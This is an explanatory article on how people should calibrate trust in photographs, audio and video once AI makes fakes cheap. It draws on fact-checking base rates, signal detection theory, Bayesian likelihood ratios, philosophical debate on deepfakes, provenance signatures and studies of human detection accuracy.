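# How people calibrate trust in evidence once fabrication is cheap

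## Evidence, fabrication and how trust is measured

Photographs, sound recordings and video have long served as evidence in courts, newsrooms and private disputes. Someone who sees a clip of a politician taking a bribe must decide how much to believe it, usually without being able to examine the file or question the person who made it. For most of the history of recording, convincing fakes were difficult to make, which gave people a strong reason to believe what they saw or heard. Generative AI, which produces images, audio, video or text from written instructions, has made such fakes much easier to produce. Researchers in psychology, communication and computer science have since tried to measure how people's trust in such evidence changes, and whether it changes by the right amount.

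Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. Much of this material, such as advertising and cartoons, deceives nobody. A deepfake is a synthetic image, audio clip or video that falsely presents a person or event as real. A recording is genuine if it captures a real event and nobody has substantially altered it since.

### Why recordings carried weight

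A photograph records the light that reaches the lens, so it depends on the scene and much less on the memory or honesty of the person who took it, whereas a witness can misremember or lie. Viewers could seldom confirm that a particular photograph came from the scene it appeared to show. They trusted photographs because faking one took source material, skill and time, and few people with a motive to deceive had all three.

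Forgers began altering photographs within a few decades of the invention of photography. A famous portrait of Abraham Lincoln from the 1860s joins his head, taken from a seated portrait by Mathew Brady, to the body of the Southern politician John C. Calhoun, and the public took it for an ordinary photograph. In Stalin's Soviet Union, retouchers airbrushed disgraced officials out of official pictures, which required the resources of a state.

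By 2004 editing software had replaced the darkroom and made photographs much easier to fake. During that year's US presidential campaign, an image circulated that appeared to show the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, at an anti-Vietnam War rally beside the actress Jane Fonda, whom some Americans regarded as a traitor for her wartime visit to Hanoi. The forger had combined a photograph of Kerry at Mineola, New York, in June 1971 with one of Fonda at Miami Beach in August 1972, then made the result look like an old newspaper clipping with a caption. The forger still had to find two photographs that would fit together, and anyone who located the originals could expose the composite.

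A forger in 2026 needs neither source photographs nor editing skill, because AI services can turn a written prompt into a finished video clip. Estimates in *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) imply that the services it examined use about 100 watt-hours of electricity per clip, including training, storage and idle machines, which costs a few cents at household prices. The paper puts the number of AI videos made in 2026 at between 6.2 and 9.5 billion. That total includes harmless videos, so it reflects how cheap production has become rather than how many fakes were made.

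After the United States took the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, into custody in January 2026, AI-generated pictures of him as a prisoner circulated. One clue to their origin was that his clothes did not match those in verified images. This is one of 112 cases studied in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that better and more widely available tools have made it easier to produce misleading content at scale. When a deepfake alters real footage, fact-checkers can often still find the original and compare the two, but a scene generated entirely by AI has no original. In 60 of the 112 cases, part of the argument against the content was that no credible source corroborated it.

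There is some evidence that access to AI tools increases the number of fakes. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tracked Community Notes, which users of the social network X write to add context to misleading posts. Notes about AI-generated images increased around the time OpenAI opened its GPT-4o image generator to free users in 2025, and notes about AI video jumped after the releases of the video models Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. This is only a correlation, and some of the rise may have come from users becoming quicker to suspect AI.

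### How common AI fakery is in late 2026

The best-known British figure comes from the fact-checking charity Full Fact, whose *What's the harm?* (2026), published on 5 October, reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) gives an informal tally of the published fact checks in which staff suspected AI, which rose from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025.

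Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied the same charity's output from January 2025 to March 2026 and put the share at 24% of all fact checks. It would have been 8% had they run the study a year earlier. Joseph O'Leary wrote the October article and is also an author of the study, so the two figures probably cover much of the same work and should not count as independent confirmation. The 24% also includes suspected cases. Of the 112 fact checks in the study, 33 reached an unequivocal verdict that AI was involved, and another 13 called it almost certain or something close to that. The other 66 used weaker language or did not assess the likelihood. Counting only the unequivocal verdicts would lower the share to roughly 7%.

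A larger problem is that fact checks are not a sample of what people see. Full Fact's staff choose claims that touch on public debate, might harm someone, have spread widely or have been flagged by Facebook and Instagram users. They often drop investigations that are inconclusive or find nothing false. The count therefore includes little genuine material, and "a quarter of fact checks" is a share of the falsehoods that a newsroom chose to cover. It does not show that a quarter of the videos in a viewer's feed are fake.

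AI's share of misleading content differs between datasets. *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), draws on figures from 35 fact-checking organisations in the EU and Norway. It reports that 235 of the 1,525 fact-checking articles they published in September 2026, or 15%, dealt with AI. That share was higher than in August and the same as in June. Chrysidis and colleagues categorised about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts on X from the years up to January 2026, using keywords and an AI model. They classed 16.3% of the misleading images and 12.8% of the misleading videos as AI-generated. The oldest technique, putting a misleading caption on real media, was still the most common, at 60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos. A test for AI cannot detect it, because the media is genuine and only the claim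 about it is false.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much of the feed itself is fabricated. At the end of August 2026, the researchers opened new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and collected posts by searching for keywords such as "war", "flood" and "trump". Annotators examined a random subset by hand and found that 43 of 400 posts from these searches, or 11%, were deepfakes. The true share may be higher, since the annotators required clear visual signs of generation or manipulation and would have missed the best fakes. The figure is not a platform-wide rate, because the keywords lead to contentious subjects, where deepfakes are presumably more common than in, for example, cookery videos.

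### Calibrated trust

The base rate is the share of items in a given setting that are fabricated, and it varies by setting. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a rate of 11% using news-related keywords, but 32% when they searched the same platforms for words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". To judge how much to trust what they see, people need some idea of the base rate where they are looking, but published figures cover only a few settings.

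Trust in a kind of evidence is calibrated when it matches how often that evidence turns out to be right. A person who feels 90% sure of each clip from a certain source is calibrated if about nine in ten of those clips are genuine. By this definition, trust should fall when fakes become more common. If the share of fakes in a feed rose from 2% to 11%, a viewer who cannot tell fakes from genuine clips should go from 98% to 89% confidence that a given clip is genuine. A survey showing that people trust video less than they used to is therefore not enough to show that they are making a mistake. They are mistaken if their trust has fallen too far or not far enough, or if they doubt the wrong items.

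The likelihood ratio measures how much a single recording should change someone's opinion. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that footage of an employee taking cash from a till would turn up in 60 of every 100 cases where the employee stole, and in 1 of every 100 where the employee did not. The ratio is 60, which makes the footage powerful evidence. A ratio of 1 would mean that the footage had no bearing on the accusation. Cheap forgery lowers the ratio by making incriminating footage of innocent people more common.

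People tend to accept what others tell or show them unless something triggers suspicion, which communication researchers call the truth default. This habit is reasonable where nearly everything is honest, because checking takes effort and mostly confirms what people already believed. But a polished fake may not trigger suspicion the way a clumsy one does with an obvious error, such as a soldier with three hands.

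### Sensitivity and criterion

Experiments on fake detection usually show people a mixture of fabricated and genuine items and ask which are which. The percentage of correct answers is a poor summary because it mixes the ability to tell fakes from genuine items with a readiness to say "fake". For example, someone who calls every item fake will label every deepfake correctly, even if they can't tell deepfakes from genuine items.

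Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for decisions under uncertainty, separates a viewer's ability to distinguish fakes from genuine items and their overall tendency to call items fake. The fake is treated as the signal, so calling a fake item fake is a hit, and calling a genuine item fake is a false alarm. Under the theory's assumptions, every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and the strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for genuine items and one for fakes. The viewer sets a cut-off and calls an item fake if the impression it gives is stronger than that.

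Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell fakes from genuine items. For a viewer who favors neither "fake" nor "genuine" as an answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct and a d′ of 2 to about 84%.

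The criterion, c, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A c of 0 means no lean, a negative value means a lean toward "fake", and a positive value means a lean toward "genuine". The truth default should therefore produce positive values. Laboratory tasks probably understate that default, because telling people to look for fakes makes them suspicious. Some researchers treat the genuine item as the signal, which reverses the sign of c.

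A viewer might at first catch 70% of fakes and wrongly reject 30% of genuine items. After months of news about deepfakes, the same viewer might catch 80% of fakes but wrongly reject 42% of genuine items, so the higher catch rate alone does not show that the viewer has become better at telling the two apart.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 70% | 80% |
| False alarms | 30% | 42% |
| z(hits) | 0.52 | 0.84 |
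| z(false alarms) | −0.52 | −0.20 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.32 |
| Correct answers if half the items are fake | 70% | 69% |
| Correct answers if 11% are fake | 70% | 60% |

The viewer now believes all items less, including genuine ones, but is no better at telling genuine items from fakes, so sensitivity has not changed. This pattern is called generalized skepticism. A study that reported only the share of fakes caught would have recorded a ten-point improvement.

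The last two rows of the table show why the base rate matters when interpreting such experiments. Many experiments use equal numbers of fake and genuine items, and in those the extra suspicion barely lowers overall accuracy. But if 11% of 1,000 posts are fake, the rate Rijsbosch and colleagues found, the extra suspicion leads people to catch 11 more fakes and reject about 107 more genuine posts.

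Under the same assumptions, if both kinds of error are equally bad and p is the base rate of fakes, the cut-off that yields the most correct answers is c = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′. For this viewer, at 11% fakes, c is about 2, which means calling nearly everything genuine. Even then, the viewer would be right only about a quarter of a percentage point more often than someone who accepted every post without looking. The best cut-off changes when a missed fake does far more damage than a false alarm, as when a bank clerk hears what seems to be the director's voice ordering a transfer.

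## How much a recording should count when faking it is cheap

To decide how far to believe a recording, a calibrated viewer needs its likelihood ratio and also the prior, which is the probability of the event before the recording turned up. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The posterior odds are the odds after the viewer takes the recording into account.

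Suppose that 1% of politicians have taken a bribe, and that a video appears to show one of them taking one. When faking is hard, such a video might exist for 30% of guilty politicians and 0.03% of innocent ones, a ratio of 1,000. If faking becomes easy, the figure for innocent politicians might rise to 3%, which cuts the ratio to 10. The table applies these illustrative numbers to 100,000 politicians.

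| | Faking is hard | Faking is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty politicians | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guilty politicians with a video | 300 | 300 |
| Innocent politicians | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Innocent politicians with a video | about 30 | 2,970 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that a politician in a video is guilty | 91% | 9% |

The 300 genuine videos have not changed, but they have lost most of their value as evidence because a viewer who cannot tell them from fakes now sees them among almost 3,000 fakes.

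The damage depends heavily on the viewer's prior. If the viewer already thought the politician was as likely guilty as not, the video would once have raised their estimate from 50% to 99.9%, and would still raise it to 91% now that fakes are cheap. Cheap fabrication therefore does little damage when a recording confirms what other evidence suggested, and a great deal when it shows something surprising. Two viewers who start from 1% and 50%, as opposing partisans might, can watch the same video, reason correctly and end up at 9% and 91%.

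### Fallis's argument that videos carry less information

A fall in this ratio is at the centre of an argument by Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reported his view that videos will carry less information once deepfakes are cheap and easy to make. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, develops the point using an account of information by another philosopher, Brian Skyrms. On this account, a signal R carries the information that S is true if R is more probable when S is true than when S is false. The amount of information depends on the ratio

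P(R | S) ÷ P(R | not-S)

which is the likelihood ratio. The amount also depends on who receives the signal. If an expert can tell a fake from a genuine video and a novice cannot, the genuine video carries more information for the expert.

Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless snakes that look like venomous ones. A coral snake's coloured bands are a good warning of venom as long as few other snakes have them. Some king snakes have similar bands but no venom, and the more of them there are, the less reliably the bands indicate venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed. The biologist David Pfennig and his colleagues tested this kind of mimicry with 1,200 life-size model snakes. According to Scientific American's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics*, the theory predicts that a harmless snake's disguise will fail where the venomous species is absent, and the results strongly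 supported it. How well the bands warn of venom depends on the local mix of snakes, just as the value of a video as evidence depends on how common fakes are where the viewer found it.

Less informative videos harm viewers. Matthews and Kidd explain in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes* that people who trust undetected fakes pick up false beliefs, while people who suspend judgement miss true beliefs that genuine videos would have given them. Fallis adds that someone who reaches the right conclusion from a genuine video may still not know that it is right, because watching videos is no longer a reliable enough way to form beliefs.

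### Why cheap imitation weakens a signal

Biologists and economists have long studied why signals stay honest when some senders have a reason to cheat. One answer is that faking a signal costs more than it brings in, even if honest signals are almost free. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, apply this idea to photography, where a convincing fake has usually cost more than an honest picture. Fake film footage cost even more. *Deepfakes & Other Falsehoods* (2020) gives the example of *Forrest Gump* (1994), in which a major studio used special effects to show President Lyndon B. Johnson giving a medal to a fictional character.

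A forger also has to consider the risk of exposure. Let B be the forger's gain if people believe the fake, L the loss if someone exposes it, r the probability of exposure and k the cost of production. Forging pays on average when

(1 − r)B − rL > k

If a forger stands to gain $10,000 from a successful fake and lose $40,000 if exposed, with a 10% risk of exposure, the expected gain before production costs is $5,000. Forging is unprofitable if the fake costs $50,000 to make, but profitable at $5, both for this forger and for everyone else in the same position. The number of fakes therefore rises as production costs fall, and the likelihood ratio drops even though honest recordings cost no more than before.

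The risk of exposure can deter forgery when cost no longer does. If that risk rises to 20%, the left side falls to zero, and forging is unprofitable even with free tools. But this only works against forgers who expect to suffer the loss. Someone posting anonymously, with no reputation to lose and little fear of prosecution, has an L close to zero and may profit even if fact-checkers usually expose their fakes.

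### Motive and independent copies

The ability to make a fake is only part of what determines how much a recording should count. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) compares three views of what makes fakes a threat to knowledge: that convincing fakes exist, that people can make them, or that a given environment has a propensity to contain them. To show the problem with counting existing fakes, he imagines a genuine video of a politician using a slur, released shortly before an election. The politician's opponents had planned to fake such a video, and cancelled only because the genuine one appeared. No such fake exists, so a count of existing fakes would miss how easily viewers could have been fooled.

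Looking only at ability, by contrast, makes the threat seem too large. Anyone can lie, yet people learn a great deal from what others tell them. Harris also imagines a society of saints who can make fakes but aren't tempted to, and argues that they would face much less of a threat. He therefore favours the propensity view, in which the danger depends on the abilities and motives of the people who make fakes and of those who remove them, as well as on automated systems that may produce fakes with little human direction.

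The propensity to fake fits well into the Bayesian calculation, because the denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability that a convincing video would reach the viewer if the event had not happened. This is the chance that someone tries to make a fake, multiplied by the chance that the attempt produces a convincing video that reaches the viewer unexposed. In the bribery example, if faking is hard, 0.3% of innocent politicians might attract an attempt and 10% of attempts succeed, which gives 0.03%. With cheap tools, 10% might attract an attempt and 30% of attempts succeed, which gives 3%.

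Harris points out that a forger has far more reason to show a politician using a slur than uttering a platitude, although both fakes are equally easy to make. If forgers tried to fake a platitude by only one politician in 10,000, and 30% of attempts still succeeded, a video of a platitude would have a likelihood ratio of 10,000, assuming genuine ones turn up as often as in the bribery example. Videos of friends and relatives also remain fairly good evidence, unless the family includes a technically skilled prankster. Harris argues that the number of deepfakes gave viewers little reason to doubt footage of a political speech, because most deepfakes at the time were pornographic.

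How often a fake deceives people depends on more than the software used to make it. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that better technical quality does not necessarily make visual misinformation more believable. The channel also matters, because a broadcaster that checks its footage stops some fakes before viewers see them.

Independent recordings can restore much of the evidential weight that a single recording loses when faking is easy. If people with no connection to each other film the same bribe, a viewer can multiply the likelihood ratios of their videos. Two videos with a ratio of 10 each raise a 1% prior to 50%, and three raise it to 91%, the figure that a single video reached when faking was hard. Reposts of the same file add nothing. Footage from several angles may not add much either, since one forger could have generated all of it.

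The absence of other recordings is also evidence. Suppose a clip shows a politician making an outrageous remark in front of 500 people, and there is no other recording of it. If the remark were real, assume there would be a 5% chance that nobody else filmed it, while a forger would almost certainly have produced only one clip. The clip's ratio then falls from 10 to about 0.5, so the lone clip roughly halves the odds that the politician made the remark.

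### How serious the loss is

Atencia-Linares and Artiga agree with Fallis that deepfakes reduce the information in videos, but deny that this is a serious threat. They argue that four things keep signals honest in both nature and photography: shared interests between sender and receiver, physical limits on faking, the cost of faking, and the punishment of cheats. Funnel-web spiders illustrate the physical limits. Rivals for a web judge each other's weight by the vibrations they cause, and a spider that is at least 10% lighter retreats. A light spider cannot easily shake the web like a heavy one, though a researcher deceived a rival by fixing a weight to a light spider's back. In photography, the camera's automatic operation similarly limits how far the photographer can interfere with the image.

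Developments since 2022 have undercut part of this defence. When Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote, a convincing deepfake still took a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, considerable time and plenty of footage of the people involved. A forger in 2026 can type a prompt and use no camera, so the automatic operation of cameras is no obstacle. Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that photographs could lose their value as signals if dishonest images became as easy to produce as honest ones. For many short clips, that has more or less happened. Their case now rests mainly on shared interests and punishment, which protect against fakes much better in a family album or a newspaper than in a feed full of anonymous accounts.

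They also argue that a signal can be worth acting on even when fakes outnumber genuine examples, and cheaper tools do not weaken this argument. If p is the probability that a recording is genuine, acting on it is worthwhile when p times the benefit of believing a genuine recording exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of believing a fake. For funny cat videos, the harm might be a tenth of the benefit, so a viewer may as well believe them if more than about 9% are genuine. For a voice message that orders a bank transfer, the harm might be 20 times the benefit, so the clerk should not act on it unless more than about 95% of such messages are genuine. People can use this rule to decide when to act on a recording, but it gives them no reason to be more confident that the recording is genuine, so it does not contradict Fallis's point about information.

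Atencia-Linares and Artiga expect fakery to be self-limiting, because a fake only works while people still trust real recordings. This is plausible for fraudsters, who need their victims to believe them. It is less plausible for propagandists of the kind Harris describes, who spread incompatible stories to leave people unsure what to believe. They succeed even if viewers stop trusting video altogether.

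*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) uses the history of photography to challenge the alarm about deepfakes. The argument, summarized in Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, is that people who learn from photographs and videos rely on others to follow social norms about using recording technology. On this view, deepfakes show that some people break those norms, as forgers have throughout the history of photography, but they create no new, general reason for doubt. In Bayesian terms, norms lower the chance that someone attempts a fake, so the objection is about how far the likelihood ratio has fallen, not how to calculate it. History offers only limited reassurance about the size of that fall, because for most of the history of photography the expense of faking also deterred forgers.

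Some philosophers worry about deepfakes even where they are rare. On one common view, a true belief counts as knowledge only if it is "safe", meaning that it could not easily have been false. Matthews and Kidd imagine a radiologist who correctly judges a scan to be free of cancer, but only by luck, because a hacker has secretly added fake tumours to all the other scans in the batch. In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Matthews (2023) considers whether videos could still provide knowledge if the probability of meeting a sophisticated deepfake were low, and argues that defenders of the safety view cannot simply switch to probabilities. One reason is that the holder of a single lottery ticket is almost certain to have lost, yet many philosophers deny that the holder knows it. Calibration is a different standard. If 98% of the videos in some setting are genuine, then 98% confidence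 that one of them is genuine is well calibrated, whether or not it amounts to knowledge.

### Unsigned recordings that pass a detector

Viewers may also have technical help. Some platforms run automated detectors, and some cameras and editing tools attach a provenance record, which states where a file came from and carries a digital signature. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate how far a viewer should believe a recording that has passed a detector but has no signature. Their formula uses four quantities:

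- π is the share of recordings in circulation that are fabricated, which is the base rate.
- q is the share of genuine recordings that carry a valid signature. The book writes this as c, but q avoids confusion with the criterion.
- s is the share of fabricated recordings that the detector flags. Engineers call this its sensitivity, but it is a hit rate and not the same as d′.
- f is the share of genuine recordings that the detector wrongly flags.

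Take 1,000 recordings, half of them fabricated, and a detector that flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine recordings. Of the 500 fakes, 50 get through. If no genuine recordings carry signatures, 475 of the 500 get through, and a recording that passes has a 475 in 525 chance of being genuine, or about 90%. If 90% of genuine recordings carry signatures, only 50 do not, and about 47.5 of those pass. The same 50 fakes get through, so an unsigned recording that passes now has only about a 49% chance of being genuine. In general,

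credibility = (1 − π)(1 − q)(1 − f) ÷ [(1 − π)(1 − q)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

The table gives the credibility of such recordings when f is 5%.

| Share fabricated (π) | s = 70%, none signed | s = 90%, none signed | s = 90%, half signed | s = 90%, nine in ten signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 30% | 88% | 96% | 92% | 69% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 83% | 49% |

Written as odds, the formula shows why signatures have such a large effect:

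odds of being genuine = [(1 − π) ÷ π] × (1 − q) × [(1 − f) ÷ (1 − s)]

Passing the stronger detector multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.1, or 9.5. When nine in ten genuine recordings carry signatures, a missing signature multiplies the odds by 0.1, which nearly cancels that gain.

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that genuine recordings lose less credibility to deepfakes when signatures are more widely used. This holds for the average genuine recording, because the signed ones become fully credible if nobody can forge a signature. In the example with half the recordings fabricated, average credibility rises from about 90% to about 95%. But the gain goes to people who sign their recordings, and anyone whose device cannot sign loses credibility through no fault of their own. The relevant q is the share of genuine recordings that still have their signatures when they reach the viewer. On an app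 that strips signatures from every file, q is zero and a missing signature is no evidence that a recording is fake.

The values for the detector may be too optimistic as well. Forgers can test their work against a detector and release only what passes, so s may be lower for the fakes in circulation than in the laboratory. If the detector catches only half of them, passing it multiplies the odds by 1.9 instead of 9.5. The formula also treats π as fixed, although π depends on how many fakes people choose to make and how widely platforms spread them. The formula sets a standard for what viewers should believe, but Darapaneni and colleagues doubt that most voters revise their beliefs this way.

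The formula also works with a person's judgement in place of the detector's, using their hit rate as s and their false-alarm rate as f. If a viewer catches 70% of fakes and wrongly rejects 30% of genuine items, deciding that an item looks genuine multiplies the odds that it is genuine by only 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. In a feed where 11% of items are fake and none carry signatures, that decision should raise the viewer's confidence that the item is genuine from 89% to 95%. If the viewer decides that an item looks fake, there is still a 78% chance that it is genuine.

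## How well people and AI models tell real from fabricated

Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled earlier deepfake experiments in a meta-analysis and found that people's accuracy was close to chance. Newer results vary widely. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, reanalysed the answers of 1,667 adults who had judged portraits with 85% accuracy, whereas accuracy was 54% in a web test from December 2025. Much of the gap comes from which fakes the researchers chose, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test material.

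### Speeches and video clips

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people rely on what a politician says or how they say it to spot fabricated speeches. The study used 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, and presented each in one of seven formats, from a transcript alone to a video with sound. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each judgement. The researchers recruited 501 people, and another 41,313 found the test through search engines or the news.

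| Format | Recruited participants | Public visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% |
| Silent video | 64% (69% with subtitles) | 65% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% |

Visitors who had only a transcript did worse than chance at telling real from fabricated. Silent video helped somewhat, and hearing the voice helped far more. That advantage shrinks as synthetic voices improve. In a second experiment, 302 participants spotted 83% of the deepfakes in which an actor impersonated the president, but only 72% of those with a software-generated voice. The software dates from 2023, and current voice clones probably give listeners fewer clues.

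In another of their experiments, Groh and colleagues set the share of fabricated speeches at either 20% or 80%, without telling participants which. The share had no statistically significant effect on how well people told fabricated speeches from genuine ones. This suggests that tests with equal numbers of fake and genuine items can fairly measure sensitivity, even though they are a poor guide to how many genuine items people would wrongly reject in daily life.

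Video is much harder to judge when it has no sound and no famous speaker. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults on 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes, such as cooking or melting glaciers. Half the clips were filmed with cameras and half were made with the AI tools Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5% correctly, with a d′ of 0.66 and a criterion close to zero, meaning they had little bias towards answering "real" or "fake". Groh and colleagues found a similar score, 64%, for silent speeches, although the fakes were of a different kind.

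All these tests made people choose between "real" and "fake", so they don't show how often people are unsure. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) also let people say they did not know. In one of their experiments, run in 2023, 365 Americans each watched a single educational video about viruses and then said whether they thought someone had digitally altered it. Of those who saw the untouched recording, 14% said yes, 39% did not know and only 47% said no. Of those who saw a version with a synthetic face and voice, 54% said yes, 28% did not know and 18% said no.

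### Still images

For *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) collected judgements of portraits through a public website between August 2025 and early 2026. Each participant saw 20 portraits, one at a time: ten genuine photographs, five images from ChatGPT-4o and five from Google's Imagen 3. The AI images recreated genuine photographs, but no participant saw two versions of the same face. Participants correctly identified 85.7% of the genuine photographs and 84.7% of the AI images.

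In the reanalysis by Kim and colleagues, accuracy fell with age, from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 87.7% in their thirties, 80.5% in their forties, 71.8% in their fifties and 65.9% in their sixties. d′ also fell, while the criterion stayed near zero in every group, so older participants were less able to tell real from fabricated but no more trusting than younger ones. The device used may explain some of the decline, since accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age among phone users but by only 0.23 among computer users. However, few older people took the test on a computer.

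The age pattern also inflates the headline figure, because the participants were volunteers and 78% of them were in their twenties or thirties. If each of the five age groups had counted equally, average accuracy would have been about 79%.

The web test in which users were 54% accurate also used pictures of ordinary men and women. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, took genuine photographs from a public collection and used their captions as prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Over 233 sessions of 20 images each, 165 users correctly identified 56% of the genuine pictures and 52% of the fakes. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%.

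Many disputes concern objects, such as a cracked phone, a dented car or a spoiled meal, rather than people. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, built a test set for these disputes, SLED-1400, from 200 genuine photographs and 1,200 synthetic counterparts. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each produced a picture from the description. The researchers then asked 136 people without forensic training to judge ten genuine and ten synthetic images each. Participants were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure". They missed 35% of the fakes and rejected 36% of the genuine photographs.

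Participants had the most trouble with receipts because they were too suspicious of them. They called 51% of genuine receipts synthetic, often pointing to creases, warping or uneven text, all of which are normal on thermal paper. Warning people to look for flaws could therefore make them worse at judging receipts. Participants were too trusting of photographs of damaged electronics and missed 43% of the fakes.

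Detection also varied widely between generators. People caught 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% of those from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 51% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The two lowest figures are slightly better than chance, though Tan and colleagues describe them as indistinguishable from it. People called 36% of genuine photographs synthetic, and if they had been guessing, they would have called about 36% of the fakes synthetic too. Against that false-alarm rate, a hit rate of 48.5% gives a d′ of about 0.33. This is equivalent to 56% correct in a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, which is far too low to settle a dispute.

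### Images that have been forwarded or re-photographed

People rarely see a picture exactly as it was originally saved. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent images through messaging and social media apps two to six times. They also printed and scanned images, or photographed them from paper, screens and projections. They asked 192 people to judge 120 pictures each, split equally between originals, forwarded copies and re-photographed or scanned copies.

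Average accuracy fell from about 69% for original images to about 55% for both forwarded images and re-photographed or scanned ones. The share of answers that people gave with some or great certainty fell from 51.8% to 38.3% for forwarded images and 22.7% for re-photographed or scanned ones. People were right to be less confident about the copies, since their judgements of them were much less reliable.

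Copied pictures of subjects such as war, disasters and politics were the hardest to judge. When the pictures had been forwarded, people called 23% of the fakes and 21% of the genuine ones AI-generated, so they could barely tell the two apart. When the pictures had been re-photographed or scanned, people did slightly worse than chance, calling 29% of the fakes and 35% of the genuine ones AI-generated. False images of these subjects can do great harm, and many of them reach people through forwarding.

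Poor quality can also make genuine footage less credible. In one experiment by Wegmann and colleagues, a filter that laid a ghostly duplicate over a genuine video lowered its average credibility rating from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. In another experiment with a weaker filter, the drop from the unfiltered version was not statistically significant.

### Why the results run from chance to 85%

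The choice of generator has the clearest effect, because it appears even when the participants and the task stay the same. In SLED-1400, the hit rate differed by 44.5 percentage points depending on the generator. In the portrait study, people identified 88.9% of the Imagen 3 faces as fake, but 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o faces. Both sets of portraits date from July 2025, so the 85% figure describes how well people recognised fakes made at that time.

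A test's difficulty also depends on how researchers select the images. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, whereas Tan and colleagues used the first image each generator completed. Hand-picked images make a test harder than an average batch would. They may also represent real forgeries better, because forgers can discard their failures too.

The studies with the highest and lowest scores both used equal numbers of fake and genuine items, so that balance does not explain the spread in scores. It does make all the scores hard to apply to daily life, where fakes are usually scarcer. Kim and colleagues calculated a d′ of 2.33 for people in their twenties. In a feed with 11% fakes, someone with that d′ would make the fewest errors with a criterion of about 0.9, which is a strong lean toward answering "genuine".

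Two studies found opposite relationships between viewing time and accuracy. Pavão's users took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and their accuracy rose with longer viewing. In the study by Tan and colleagues, accuracy was 72% for the fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 61% for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. Both patterns could be true. A few more seconds may let someone notice a flaw, while taking two minutes is mostly a sign that there is no flaw to find. Neither study assigned viewing times at random, so neither shows what would happen if people slowed down.

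A likelihood ratio is the easiest way to compare how useful these abilities are in practice. The table gives this ratio for the average results, calculated as the share of genuine items people accept divided by the share of fakes they miss.

| Material | Fakes caught | Genuine items rejected | Effect of "looks genuine" on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches on video with sound (Groh and colleagues) | 87% | 15% | × 6.5 |
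| Portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 85% | 14% | × 5.6 |
| Original images (Li and colleagues) | 56% | 17% | × 1.9 |
| Legal photographs, all generators (Tan and colleagues) | 65% | 36% | × 1.9 |
| Silent everyday clips (Xue and colleagues) | 62% | 37% | × 1.6 |
| Legal photographs, hardest generator (Tan and colleagues) | 49% | 36% | × 1.2 |
| Forwarded images (Li and colleagues) | 35% | 25% | × 1.2 |
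| Hand-picked pictures of people (Pavão) | 52% | 44% | × 1.2 |

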